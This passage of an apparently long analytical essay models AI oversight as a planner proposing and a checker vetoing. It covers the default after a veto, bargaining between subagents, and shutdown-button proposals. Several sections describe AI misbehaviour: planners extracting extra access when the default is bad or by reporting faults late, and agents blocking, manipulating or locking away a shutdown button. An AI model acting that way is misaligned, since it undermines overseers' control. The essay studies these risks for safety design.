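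Other patterns in the data also fit the model. When the president wanted more spending, these agencies received about 2% more money for each ten-percentage-point rise in the Democrats' share of the House Appropriations Committee, and about 3% more in election years. Neither factor made much difference when the president wanted less, presumably because his veto already limited what Congress could do. Presidents vetoed 18 appropriations bills in the period, none of them for spending too little, although Jimmy Carter's veto of a 1978 public works bill looked at first like an exception.

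The theory predicts an effect of zero for presidents who want more, and 0.461 is clearly above that. Kiewiet and McCubbins point out that presidents can also persuade, campaign and grant favours, and may gain from Congress's habit of bundling many items into one bill. They could not observe what Congress wanted, so they inferred it by comparing the request with the final appropriation, the figure they were trying to explain. Sorting the cases this way could by itself produce a difference, which they tried to avoid by weighting each case by an estimated probability that the president was in the stronger position. They also had to predict the requests from other variables, and the predictions were only moderately accurate.

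This is weaker evidence about the default than Oregon's, because Congress writes the temporary measures itself. But it shows why a proposer may not want the harshest default available. The appropriations committees could let funding fall to zero and then demand large concessions for restoring it. Kiewiet and McCubbins argue that this threat usually wouldn't be credible, because the committee members don't want the agencies to close either. The rest of Congress would also punish a committee that tried it. Kiewiet and McCubbins describe the custom of funding at last year's rate as insurance against extortion.

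They also note a case where the default is too high. If Congress fails to renew farm price supports, the supports return to levels set in 1938, far above the current ones. They argue that the veto then helps only a president who wants *more* than Congress does. A veto is useful to someone who prefers the default to the proposal, but a checker may prefer the proposal. A checker that wants a more thorough repair than the planner offers gains nothing by threatening to refuse, because refusal means no repair at all.

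### Setters and responders in the laboratory

In a laboratory, experimenters can set the default and pay people according to the outcome, so they know what each player should want. Palfrey (2014), in *Experiments in Political Economy*, points out that the setter model is closely related to the ultimatum game. The setter corresponds to the player who proposes how to divide the money, and the median voter to the player who can refuse. If both players care only about money, the proposer should keep almost all of it.

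Eavey and Miller (1983), in *Bureaucratic Agenda Control*, tested whether a setter can get as much as the model predicts. In the version that gave the setter the most power, the setter made one offer to a voting group, and a default known in advance took effect if the offer failed. The model predicts that the setter will propose the option it likes best among those a majority prefers to the default. Eavey and Miller found that control of the agenda put setters in a position to bargain but did not let them impose that option.

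Another of their experiments suggests why. Earlier researchers had found that small committees with a convener, a member who controls which proposals come to a vote, usually chose the option that theory predicted. But that option also gave everyone a reasonable payoff. Eavey and Miller designed a game in which the predicted option and the fair option were different. Eight of ten three-person committees chose the fair one. Five-person committees gave similar results, with somewhat more variation.

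Fairness is the natural explanation, but Palfrey describes another. Stephen Salant and Eban Goodstein proposed that people do not bother to overturn an outcome for a small gain. They used their own experiments to estimate how large a gain people need before they act, then applied the estimate to Eavey and Miller's game. Only the predicted outcome and the fair outcome were stable, so the committees could have reached the fair one without caring about fairness. On this account, larger payments should bring behaviour closer to the theory. In Morris Fiorina and Charles Plott's committee experiments, results did vary less when the stakes were higher.

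The ultimatum game gives clearer evidence that people will give up money to refuse an offer. Since Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first such experiment in 1982, proposers in many laboratories have typically offered 40 to 50% of the money, although in theory they could keep nearly all of it. Responders have often refused offers below about 20%. Proposers are partly being generous, since many people give something away even when the other player can't refuse. But they give less in that case, so fear of refusal must also raise their offers.

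People may refuse a low offer because they are angry at the proposer, dislike unequal shares, or want to be known as someone who does not accept bad terms. The differences between these motives matter for AI because a designer could build in some without the others. For example, a checker could penalize unequal gains without feeling anything like anger.

People do not always punish a proposer who takes advantage, either. In *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy studied committees that voted on a series of proposals in an order the chair controlled. Chairs arranged the order to suit themselves, but the other members punished them only weakly, because chairs returned favours more often than ordinary members did. In a lasting relationship, a proposer seems able to offset some resentment by being useful in other ways.

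Adding a second proposer may not limit the first one's bargaining power. *Bureaucratic Competition and Agenda Control* (Eavey, 1987) examined competing proposers in three-person committees and concluded that merely duplicating a bureau was not enough. Running two copies of the same planner may not help much if both propose the same extra access.

### A checker that expects more than the default

A checker that approves any plan at least as good as the default would accept offers that many people in the ultimatum game refuse out of resentment. The restraint of human proposers is therefore a poor guide to what a planner could obtain from such a checker. A language model acting as the checker might have learned human habits of refusal from its training text, but experiments on people cannot show whether it has, or how strong those habits are.

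A designer can build in something similar by requiring a margin. Suppose the checker approves a plan only if it is worth at least m more than the default. The largest concession then falls from (B − r)/c to (B − r − m)/c. Alternatively, the checker could insist on a share s of the gap between the clean repair and the default, which limits the concession to (1 − s)(B − r)/c. With B = 100 and c = 10, as before, a margin of 20 and a share of 40% give these limits:

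| Default value (r) | No margin | Margin of 20 | Share of 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 12 | 10 | 7.2 |
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| 70 | 3 | 1 | 1.8 |

Both rules reduce the planner's leverage at every default in the table, but the planner still gains leverage as the default gets worse. The laboratory finding that proposers fall short of the maximum is therefore compatible with Oregon's evidence that setters gain from a bad default. People may concede less at every default because of their sense of fairness, while still conceding more when the default is worse.

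Demanding a margin over the default hurts the checker whenever the planner fails to adjust. With a default of 0 and a margin of 20, the checker refuses a plan with nine units of access, which is worth 10 to it, and ends up 10 worse off. If the default is −20, it refuses a plan with eleven units, which is worth −10, and again loses 10. A checker that demands a 40% share can lose far more. At a default of −20, it would refuse a plan with eight units even though the plan is worth 40 more than the default. At a default of 70, the same rule never loses it more than 12. A checker that insists on a fair share therefore stands to lose the most where the default is worst, as the voters of Estacada found.

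These refusals are worthwhile only if the planner, or the people who train it, learn to scale back its proposals. The simulated proposers described earlier had thousands of offers to learn from. A deployed planner that no one retrains and keeps no memory between tasks cannot learn this way. It could still propose less if its instructions described the checker's rule, or if developers had trained it against a checker with the same margin. Otherwise, the checker would be worse off for refusing, and the planner would go on making the same requests.

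## Subagents that each hold a veto, and what they get if they disagree

In the setter model, one side makes an offer and the other can only accept or refuse it. Some theorists instead model an AI system or a person as several *subagents*, parts with their own goals, and give each one a veto. If no subagent has the sole right to propose, they can bargain over the gap between the best plan and the default. A better default still helps whoever holds a veto, but how much depends on how the subagents bargain.

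### Two friends and a pizza

In 2019, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued for modelling systems as groups of subagents that each hold a veto. Many theorists hold that a system which never wastes resources must behave as if it maximizes one *utility function*, a score that ranks every possible outcome. Wentworth thought that financial markets were an exception, because each trader can refuse a deal that would leave them worse off. A committee whose members must all agree to any change works similarly. It may refuse to swap A for B and also refuse to swap B for A, because a different member objects each time. Its preferences are *incomplete*, meaning that it does not rank some pairs of outcomes. It keeps whichever outcome it has, so its default is the present state. Wentworth argued that any system with incomplete preferences that nobody can exploit behaves like such a committee,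 and he suspected that people do too.

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, illustrate this with two friends who share a pizza and rate the toppings differently:

| Topping | Value to David | Value to John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

The friends get a few chances to swap their pizza for a randomly chosen one, and they swap only if both prefer the new one. If they have cheese, they will accept any other topping. If they have mushroom, they will accept pepperoni or sausage, but John vetoes anchovy. If they have anchovy or pepperoni, they will accept only sausage. So someone who wanted to give them anchovy would succeed if they had cheese but fail if they had mushroom. A worse default makes them easier to satisfy, as in the setter model, but here each pizza they accept becomes the default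 for the next offer.

No single score can describe the pair's choices. They won't trade anchovy for mushroom or pepperoni, or either of those for anchovy, so all three would need equal scores. But both friends prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

Wentworth had thought such a committee could last. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) persuaded him that its members would do better by making contracts with each other. John could promise not to veto a change from mushroom to anchovy if David promised not to veto a change from anchovy to pepperoni. Together, the two changes turn mushroom into pepperoni, which both friends like.

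The friends may have to randomize to make this fair. Suppose that over many evenings John's veto leaves them with mushroom ten times, and David's leaves them with anchovy forty times. If both gave up these vetoes, David would gain 2 points on ten evenings and lose 1 point on forty, so he would not agree. But John could give up his veto every time and David could give up his on a random quarter of the occasions. Ten mushroom pizzas would then become anchovy and ten anchovy pizzas would become pepperoni, leaving each friend 10 points better off.

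*Why Not Subagents?* generalizes this. Whenever a committee prefers B to A but cannot rank C against either, its members can find a randomized contract that replaces some A with B and leaves the amount of C unchanged. They have a reason to keep making such contracts until no such case remains. By then they have promised not to use the vetoes they still hold, and the committee behaves like a single agent with one utility function.

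The argument is an intuitive sketch, and Wentworth and Lorell list several gaps in it. The friends think ahead when they sign a contract but not when they trade. They also need to agree on which offers are likely. If they expect different offers, there may be no contract that suits both, although they could then bet with each other.

This matters for AI because Elliott Thornley proposed using incomplete preferences to build agents that people can shut down. An agent that does not rank being shut down against carrying on might have no reason to interfere with its off switch. But *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* (2023) describes how contracts could undermine this. An agent with no preference between two groups of outcomes might keep the overall probability of each group the same, while manipulating the switch to get outcomes it prefers within one group.

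### Two subagents and a shutdown button

Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, tried to design a committee without this problem. They wanted an AI that responds to a shutdown button, has no wish to manipulate the button, and builds any further AI systems to behave the same way. MIRI had found it hard to get all three at once.

In the simplified problem, the AI acts once before somebody has a chance to press the button, and again after seeing whether it was pressed. Either action could be a large project, such as creating other agents.

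The AI contains two subagents. The task subagent cares about the work people want done, and the shutdown subagent cares about shutting down. If either vetoes an action, the AI takes a default action instead. The subagents can negotiate and sign binding contracts.

The subagents also plan on different assumptions about the button. The task subagent plans as if something outside the world will set the button to "unpressed", whatever anyone does, while the shutdown subagent plans as if it will be set to "pressed". In causal modelling notation, the task subagent maximizes the expected value of its utility function u₁ given do(unpressed), and the shutdown subagent maximizes the expected value of its utility function u₂ given do(pressed). Here "do" means that nothing within the world causes the button's state, so the AI cannot affect it.

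Wentworth and Lorell claim that the subagents will bet all their influence on the button. The task subagent gives up control of the second action if the button is pressed. It expects to lose nothing by this, because it is sure the button won't be pressed. The shutdown subagent is sure the button will be pressed, so it gives up control if the button is not pressed. The AI therefore does its work until somebody presses the button, and then shuts down. The design deliberately uses one of the gaps in the earlier argument, that members with different beliefs can bet with each other.

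Second, both subagents must expect the first action to be at least as good as the default. Before anyone presses the button, the task subagent might want to build a successor that ignores it, but the shutdown subagent would expect this to turn out worse than the default and would veto it, which keeps shutdown possible.

Third, the AI should have no reason to manipulate the button, since neither subagent plans as if it could. Wentworth and Lorell are least confident of this claim. They thought bets with outside agents, who do not share the subagents' odd assumptions, might give the AI a reason to manipulate the button.

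### When one subagent is happy with the default

Wentworth and Lorell call the choice of default action the "first and most important" of the problems that the design adds. Doing nothing is the obvious choice, since people would like the default to be fairly harmless, but it may perfectly satisfy a subagent that wants the system to shut down. That subagent would then veto every action, and the AI would be useless.

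The designers could choose a default that the shutdown subagent dislikes, but this gives the task subagent leverage. Suppose the shutdown subagent puts a value of 100 on a plan that does useful work and leaves the system easy to turn off, and loses 10 for each process that would be hard to stop. By the formula from the setter model, it will accept no such processes if the default is worth 100 to it, at most one if the default is worth 90, and up to ten if the default is worth 0. The designers therefore want a default that is only slightly worse for the shutdown subagent than a good agreement.

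If the shutdown subagent's goal requires some activity, the subagent would gain from an agreement that lets it carry out a proper shutdown. For example, an AI that does nothing may leave its helper programs running, while a proper shutdown would close them.

A commenter on the proposal suggested creating the gain artificially. The default would be to do nothing, but the AI could also do nothing and give the shutdown subagent one extra point of reward. The task subagent could promise to take that option if the button is pressed. It would lose nothing by its own measure, and the shutdown subagent would accept a first action that lowered its reward by up to one point. The size of the extra reward would therefore limit the loss that the task subagent could impose on the shutdown subagent.

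Another commenter thought that choosing the default was almost certainly as hard as the original problem. The objection has some force, because *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* assumes that the default is not the best outcome for either subagent, and somebody would still have to write a shutdown goal that made this true.

The shutdown subagent might also veto any long-term investment. One commenter imagined a default that yields 0 in every period and an investment that yields −1 in the first period and 10 in each later period. People would usually want the AI to invest, but the shutdown subagent is certain that the AI will shut down after the first period, so it counts only the loss of 1. Wentworth replied that those numbers are the task subagent's utility, and that the shutdown subagent's could be completely unrelated. A shutdown subagent that doesn't care about money would not object to spending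 it. This answers the example, but the shutdown subagent would still object to an investment that makes shutdown harder, such as building a large network of helper agents.

In such a case the shutdown subagent might accept a first action that is bad for it in return for control of the second. That depends on what it would get by refusing. If vetoing the first action also cancels the contract about the second, the subagent has more to lose and will tolerate a worse first action. If the contract survives the veto, the subagent can refuse the investment and still control the shutdown. A designer therefore has to specify which later agreements a veto cancels, as well as what the system does next.

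Adding subagents makes agreement harder still. To handle a button that someone could press at any time, Wentworth and Lorell would include one subagent for each possible time of the first press. Each would have a veto, so a plan could include only what every subagent would accept. One commenter pointed out that with enough subagents, at least one veto would be nearly certain even if each subagent had only a small chance of vetoing. If a hundred subagents each independently vetoed 1% of plans, about 63% of plans would fail. Another commenter replied that subagents for neighbouring times would be nearly identical, so they would tend to veto the same plans.

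### Bargaining over the gains

The vetoes ensure that each subagent does at least as well as under the default, but they do not determine which of the acceptable plans the subagents will choose. Game theorists usually start with a solution from Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), which considers two rational people who know each other's preferences and bargain equally well. The *disagreement point* is what each would get without an agreement, and Nash measures their gains from there.

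Nash set several conditions for a reasonable agreement. There should be no other agreement that both people would prefer. If the possibilities are symmetrical, the two should gain equally. Removing options they would not have chosen should not change the agreement, and neither should changing the units in which each person's utility is measured. Nash proved that the only rule that meets these conditions is to choose the agreement that maximizes the product of the two gains.

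In one of Nash's examples, Bill and Jack can barter but have no money. Under the rule, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60. If Bill could make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, he would do better to offer only the book for the same three things. He would gain 18 and Jack would gain nothing, because Jack values the book as much as the three things he gives up.

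Suppose a planner and a veto holder have 100 points of value to divide, and both get 0 if they disagree. Nash's rule maximizes the product of their gains over the default, so each gets 50. If the default becomes worth 40 to the veto holder, 60 points remain to be gained. The product is largest when each gains 30, so the veto holder gets 40 + 30 = 70. If the planner instead makes a single offer, the veto holder gets exactly what the default is worth, so its share rises from 0 to 40.

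The better default thus gives the veto holder 20 more points under Nash's rule and 40 more under a single offer. A veto holder that can bargain already gets half the gains, so a better default helps it less.

In the running example of the repair, the same rule gives the planner half of its leverage if it gets no access without an agreement and values each unit of access equally. The planner then gets 5 units instead of 10 when the default is worth 0 to the checker, and 1.5 instead of 3 when the default is worth 70.

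However, Nash's rule leaves out how the parties bargain. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) reviews models that specify who makes offers and when. If only one side can make offers, it has all the bargaining power. If the two sides take turns, are equally patient, and can reply almost immediately, they split the value roughly equally.

These models also distinguish a disagreement point from an *outside option*, something that a bargainer can leave the table to take. Under alternating offers, an outside option makes no difference if it is worth less than the bargainer would get by staying. If it is worth more, the other side has to match it. With 100 to divide and nothing for the planner if they disagree, the veto holder's share is therefore about:

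| Value of the alternative to the veto holder | Single offer from the planner | Nash's rule, alternative as disagreement point | Alternating offers, alternative as outside option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 40 | 40 | 70 | 50 |
| 70 | 70 | 85 | 70 |

A fallback worth 40 could thus be very useful to two subagents that take turns, or no use at all. It works more like a disagreement point if the system runs it for as long as they fail to agree, and more like an outside option if one of them must break off the talks to get it.

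### When the planner's own alternative matters

Suppose the default is worth 40 to the veto holder and now 20 to the planner. There are 40 points left to gain, so Nash's rule gives each side 20 more than it would get from the default. The veto holder's share falls from 70 to 60. If the planner would instead lose 20 points under the default, the veto holder's share rises to 80, because the planner has more to gain from an agreement.

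If the planner makes a single offer and knows the veto holder will accept 40, it offers 40 whatever it would get after a veto, unless that is worth more than the 60 points it would get from an agreement. In that case, it won't make an acceptable offer at all. A developer who penalizes a planner for rejected proposals therefore shouldn't expect it to request less if it already knows exactly what the checker will accept, though a planner that was unsure might become more cautious.

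Subagents can also differ in bargaining power. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to give the task subagent most of it, so that the AI would mostly work on its task. A commenter asked what this could mean if each subagent already had a veto. One answer comes from a generalized form of Nash's rule, which A.H. (2024) describes in *Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn't solve the Shutdown Problem*. This form raises each subagent's gain to an exponent before multiplying the results, and a larger exponent favours that subagent.

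If the default is worth 40 points to the veto holder and 0 to the planner, and the two have equal bargaining power, they split the remaining 60 points equally. If the planner has nine times as much power, it gets 54 of those points and the veto holder gets 6, which brings the veto holder's total to 46. As the planner's advantage grows, that total approaches the 40 points the veto guarantees, which is also what the veto holder gets under a single offer. Giving the task subagent most of the power therefore makes the shutdown subagent depend more on the default.

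The commenter's deeper worry was that the subagents might ignore any such allocation. Each of *n* subagents could demand an equal share and threaten to veto everything until it got one. Whether this was worth doing would depend on how that subagent expected the others to respond.

Binmore and colleagues point out that if one side could commit itself to accepting no less than 60, the other could do no better than accept 40, and that the same reasoning could support any other split. But they doubt that bargainers can often make such commitments, because the other side can ignore a threat that it would not be in the threatener's interest to carry out. An AI whose subagents can sign binding contracts may be different. If a subagent could also bind itself alone, its threats would be easier to believe. If two subagents commit themselves to incompatible demands, the system ends up with its default.

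The commenter suggested three remedies and found problems with each. The first was to make bargaining power depend on how much computation each subagent may use, which would be chaotic. Another was to give the subagents beliefs that make threats look too risky, but these would be hard to design and might distort how the AI deals with the rest of the world.

The third was to make some vetoes work only part of the time, which could destroy the protection they give. Suppose a planner is dividing 100 points with a veto holder whose default is worth 40, and the veto works only 30% of the time. The planner could make an acceptable offer and keep 60 points, or demand all 100 and get at least 70 on average. If it demanded everything, the veto holder would get 40 points 30% of the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 12.

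### Nash's rule as a geometric average

Garrabrant (2022), in *The Geometric Expectation*, gives another way to understand Nash's rule, in which you choose an agreement without knowing which of the two parties you will be. Comparing the ordinary average of the two gains doesn't help you choose how to divide 60 points, because every division averages 30.

Garrabrant's alternative is the *geometric* average, which for two equally likely possibilities is the square root of the product of their values. Splitting the 60 points equally gives a geometric average of 30, a split of 50 and 10 gives about 22, and a split of 60 and 0 gives 0. Maximizing the geometric average gives the same result as Nash's rule, since taking the square root does not change which split has the largest product. Unequal bargaining powers correspond to unequal chances of being each party.

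Adding a fixed amount to one party's gains can change how a geometric average ranks the options, as one commenter on Garrabrant's essay pointed out, though it never changes the ranking under an ordinary average. If we count the veto holder's gains from 0, the best split of the 100 points is 50 each. If we count from 40, the veto holder gets 70 and the other party gets 30. An AI designer who combines two goals with a geometric average must therefore choose a zero point for each goal, and that choice affects the result even if the system never uses the default.

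### Why multiplying two goals does not give a safe off switch

A.H. tried to build a shutdownable agent by applying Nash's rule directly. The agent has a task utility and a shutdown utility, both between 0 and 1, and tries to maximize the expected value of their product. If somebody presses the shutdown button and the agent does not shut down, the shutdown utility is 0, so the product is 0 however well the agent does its task. The agent will therefore obey the button.

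An agent that maximizes the product of its task utility and its shutdown utility can have a reason to block the shutdown button before anyone presses it. Suppose its task utility is 0.9 if it carries on and 0.3 if it shuts down, and its shutdown utility is 1 if it obeys a pressed button and 0.5 if nobody presses the button. The product is 0.3 if somebody presses the button and 0.45 if nobody does, so with an even chance of a press, the agent expects 0.375. Even if blocking the button cut its task utility from 0.9 to 0.8, the agent would prefer to block it, because the product would then be 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

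Changing the numbers can reverse the problem. If the shutdown utility for an unpressed button is 0.2, the agent gets only 0.18 by carrying on, so it has a reason to get somebody to press the button. If that value is one third, the two products are equal and the agent is indifferent, but only for that particular first action. Another action might leave the task utility at 0.6 if the agent carries on, and the agent would again prefer a press. A.H. concludes that the agent is indifferent only by coincidence, unless designers adjust its utilities to keep it so, a method that has its own problems.

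Nash's rule multiplies the two parties' expected utilities, whereas A.H.'s agent multiplies the utilities in each outcome and then takes the expected value. The agent also measures utilities from the bottom of their scales instead of from a default action. Even if it multiplied expected utilities, it would still have a reason to influence the button. In the first example, the result would be 0.45 if a press were impossible, about 0.47 if its chance were one in four, and 0.3 if it were certain.

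Wentworth replied to A.H. that the missing piece was the assumption each subagent makes about the button. In the same example, the task subagent expects 0.9 because it assumes that nobody will press the button, and the shutdown subagent expects 1 because it assumes that somebody will. Neither number depends on the real chance of a press, so the subagents gain nothing by changing it.

Each subagent's assumption about the button has to concern an outside intervention, as an exchange about *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* shows. A commenter imagined three equally likely situations, in which somebody presses the button, nobody presses it, or the AI gets control of it. AI control is worth 6 to the task subagent and −6 to the shutdown subagent, while the other situations are worth 0 to both. Suppose each subagent considers only the situations in which the button ends up as it assumes. If they agree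 not to press the button when they control it, the task subagent expects 3 and the shutdown subagent expects 0. If they agree to press it, the task subagent expects 0 and the shutdown subagent expects −3. Both prefer to leave it unpressed, so they would manipulate the button together.

Under the proposal's assumption, something outside the world sets the button in all three situations, so the task subagent expects 2 and the shutdown subagent expects −2, whatever they agree to do with the button. Wentworth explained that the commenter had used an ordinary conditional probability instead of an intervention, and the commenter accepted this.

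The design works by making both subagents act on false beliefs. One commenter noted that the AI would bet heavily that the button has nothing to do with the person pressing it, and would lose money to anyone who knew better. Wentworth thought both subagents would want an accurate reading of the button, since each expects the reading to favour it. But neither has any reason to make sure people can reach the button. One commenter suggested that the AI might lock it in a vault to stop people from interfering with the reading. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their design does not make the AI keep the button working or its operators alive.

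## When rejection stops the system

A designer who says a system stops after a veto could mean at least four things: it skips one action and carries on, pauses until a person answers, ends the task, or moves to a fixed safe state. Each leaves the web service in a different condition, so each gives the checker a different r and the planner different leverage.

### Four meanings of stopping

If the system skips one action, r is the value of everything it does instead. Skipping the repair package leaves the fault in place, but the agent might still divert some customers to a spare server. Skipping an action can also leave things worse than if the agent had never started, as when it shuts the service down to change a setting and then can't run the command to restart it. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), by contrast, blocking an action raised the agents' success rate because the action would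 have silently corrupted the system they were working on.

The service keeps failing while the agent is paused for approval, so r depends on how quickly somebody answers and on what happens if nobody does. In OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the software records a request for approval instead of running the action, saves the agent's state, and resumes the same run when the answer comes, which may be much later. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to "fail closed", which means treating a missing answer as a refusal. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) requires a robot to keep itself in a safe state and alert the operator if its handover to a person fails.

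When a veto ends the task, the agent takes none of its remaining steps and leaves any partly finished work incomplete. *AgentSpec* (2025), a language for writing safety rules for agents, defines ending the task as replacing the planned action with one that marks the task as finished.

A rule in the same language can instead trigger a predefined action, such as slowing a car or switching on its hazard lights. A designer can use such a rule to move a system to a fixed safe state, which for the web service could be a holding page that takes no orders.

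With B = 100 and c = 10, as before, illustrative values for a service that is failing at night might be:

| After the veto | What happens to the service | r | Largest concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the package | The agent diverts some customers to a spare server | 20 | 8 |
| Pause for a person | It fails for five hours, until an engineer wakes and repairs it | 40 | 6 |
| End the task | It fails all night and corrupts some orders | −20 | 12 |
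| Move to a safe state | Customers see a holding page | 0 | 10 |

This ranking could easily change. If no engineer wakes up, a pause is worth as little as ending the task. The holding page prevents corrupted orders, but the site still sells nothing while it is up, so in this case it leaves the planner more leverage than a pause does.

Some systems skip a forbidden action at first but end the run after repeated attempts. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for enforcing procedural rules on agents, has a setting that does this. Another of its settings also skips the action, but if the agent's next call is identical, the system treats the repetition as deliberate and runs it. This second setting is more a warning than a veto, because a planner that repeats its call gets what it asked for, whatever r is.

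### What it costs to wait

Suppose a veto ends the task and nobody makes the repair later. If the service is slow but still working, the repair is routine, with r = 0 and e* = 10. The outage, with r = −20, raises e* by only two units, because the prospect of no repair already gave the planner ten.

Most routine repairs can wait, however, and this makes a much larger difference. Suppose that somebody will make a clean repair after h hours, and that each hour until then costs d. The default is then worth r = B − d·h, and putting this into the formula for leverage gives

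(B − r)/c = d·h/c.

The planner's leverage no longer depends on the value of the repair. It now equals the total loss from waiting divided by the loss from each unit of access.

| Cost per hour (d) | Hours until a clean repair (h) | r | Largest concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 12 | 10 | −20 | 12 |
| 12 | 1 | 88 | 1.2 |

A slow service that waits ten hours for help gives the planner one unit of leverage. A failing service gives it twelve units for the same wait, but only 1.2 if help is an hour away. A company can therefore reduce the planner's leverage by slowing the damage or shortening the wait, without changing the planner or the checker.

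Deadlines make the change abrupt. If the service must work by 9 a.m., when a sale opens, and an engineer needs two hours to fix it, a veto at 6 a.m. means an early phone call, but a veto at 7:30 means the service misses the start of the sale. The planner's leverage jumps at 7, the last moment when somebody other than the planner could start the repair and still finish in time. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) describes a similar limit for cars, the *fault-tolerant time interval*, within which a car must reach a safe state before a failure becomes critical.

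These conclusions follow from the model. The closest measurement in a human institution comes from Oregon, where school boards proposed larger budgets when a rejection would keep the schools closed. A planner might also gain by creating urgency, for instance by reporting a fault late. The section on planners that can change the default covers this.

### A simulated chemical plant

Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, built a test in which doing nothing has measurable consequences. They simulated a hypothetical plant that turns isopropanol into acetone in a reactor and purifies it in a distillation column. Eight ordinary controllers hold temperatures, pressures and levels steady. Eleven protective interlocks override the controllers when a quantity passes its limit, and six of these also shut the plant down. A language model above both layers proposes up to three commands at a time,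 such as starting a spare pump or reducing the feed, but it cannot bypass the interlocks.

Of 20 scenarios with one to three faults each, 18 ended in a plant stop when no agent was used, at a loss of $399,000 compared with running the plant without faults. An assumed fixed charge of $20,000 per stop makes up $360,000 of that loss, so the dollar figure mostly reflects the number of stops.

How quickly this plant shut down without intervention depended on the fault. It took about seven minutes after the pump that returns liquid to the column failed, but more than three hours with a faulty pressure sensor. If a checker refuses a plan after the pump failure, a second plan may not arrive before the shutdown. With the faulty sensor, the checker can refuse several plans with little harm.

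The study compared five ways of deciding whether a proposal should run. The simplest ran any command that the interface could carry out. In another, a second call to the same language model acted as a judge. A third simulated the next 30 minutes under each proposal. The other two used fixed checks on the agent's evidence, authority and procedures, one with a similar simulation and one without. Four language models made proposals at the start of a fault and after serious new alarms, with these numbers of plant stops out of 20:

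| Model | No validation | Language-model judge | Simulation | Fixed checks | Fixed checks and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

The method made a large difference only for Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model. Its stops fell from 13 to 7 with the fixed checks and rose to 15 with the judge. Each combination of model, method and scenario ran once, so differences of one or two stops may be due to chance.

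Much of the improvement from 13 to 7 seems to have come from getting the Llama model to act, so it probably doesn't represent six vetoed bad proposals. In the four scenarios where a single pump failed, the unchecked model did nothing. With the fixed checks, it started the spare pump within two and a half minutes. The checks make the agent fill in a structured record and show it what is missing, which Vyas and Mercangöz suggest may have guided the model towards a useful command.

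The methods also differed in what they did after a rejection. The agent could make up to four proposals per decision. If the judge or the fixed checks refused them all, the system sent no new command, but the ordinary controllers and interlocks kept working. "No action" therefore left a faulty plant under its usual control, which is a much better default than no control at all. The method that used simulation alone could instead run the best of the refused proposals if it improved on doing nothing. In separate runs where GPT-5 nano could decide every five minutes, this method accepted the first proposal in only 3% of decisions, so its fallback must have mattered a good deal. The study did not test the fallback separately from the validator, so we can't tell how many stops a better default alone would have prevented.

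Some scenarios are more informative about r. In one, a drum was leaking and the unchecked GPT-5 nano lowered the drum's target level, which drained it faster. The plant stopped at about 23 minutes, compared with 46 minutes with no agent. Refusing that proposal would have been right even though the plant was heading for a shutdown by default.

In four others the condenser lost most of its cooling. An emergency helps a planner only if the planner can do something about it, and an offline search found no single permitted action that would keep the plant within its limits, although a combination might have.

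The simulated clock stopped while the models deliberated, so the results leave out the harm from pausing, which could be large. With Mistral 7B, a decision that used the simulation took 405 seconds on average, nearly as long as the plant lasted after the column's pump failed.

Vyas and Mercangöz report no planner that exploited the default, and the available commands included nothing comparable to the administrator rights. Their work is evidence that the value of doing nothing varies greatly from fault to fault, but they did not test whether AI planners ask for more when that value is low.

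### Safe states and backup controllers

Safety engineers have long had to decide what a machine should do when its main controller fails or loses their trust. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021) defines a safe state as one in which the system poses no unreasonable risk. Some machines are safe once they are switched off, such as the robot vacuum cleaner that *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives as an example. But a driverless car on a motorway may have to slow down gradually and warn the traffic behind it.

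A car that cannot finish its trip therefore aims for a *minimal risk condition*, such as standing on the hard shoulder. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* points out that the least risky condition available may still be unacceptably risky, in which case it isn't a safe state. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, notes that the manoeuvre to reach this condition might also cause a collision when other traffic does not behave as the plan assumes.

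When switching a system off would not quickly make it safe, engineers make it *fail-operational*, so that it keeps working for a limited time after a failure, usually with reduced functions. This requires redundant parts. In setter-model terms, buying them in advance raises r.

The best-known design of this kind is the *Simplex architecture*, which engineers first used to test complicated new controllers on machines that could do serious harm. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody can guarantee, a safe controller that usually performs less well, and a monitor that switches control between them. Engineers now use learned models as the high-performance controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) says the arrangement lets the learned controller act only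 while the conditions for safety hold, but does not make that controller verifiable.

The monitor has to switch while the backup can still recover, or r collapses just when the checker needs it. A backup that needs 50 metres to stop a car is no use 20 metres from a wall. At every step, the monitor must therefore check whether the backup could still recover after the proposed action, and veto the action if it couldn't, even if the action looks harmless now.

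The repair agent could have a similar fallback. Suppose the company keeps a tested script that restores last week's configuration, and that doing so is worth 60 during an outage. The largest concession then falls from 12 units to 4. But if an earlier step in the agent's plan deletes the old configuration, the script fails and the largest concession returns to 12 units. A checker that approves steps one at a time should count the loss of the fallback against that earlier step.

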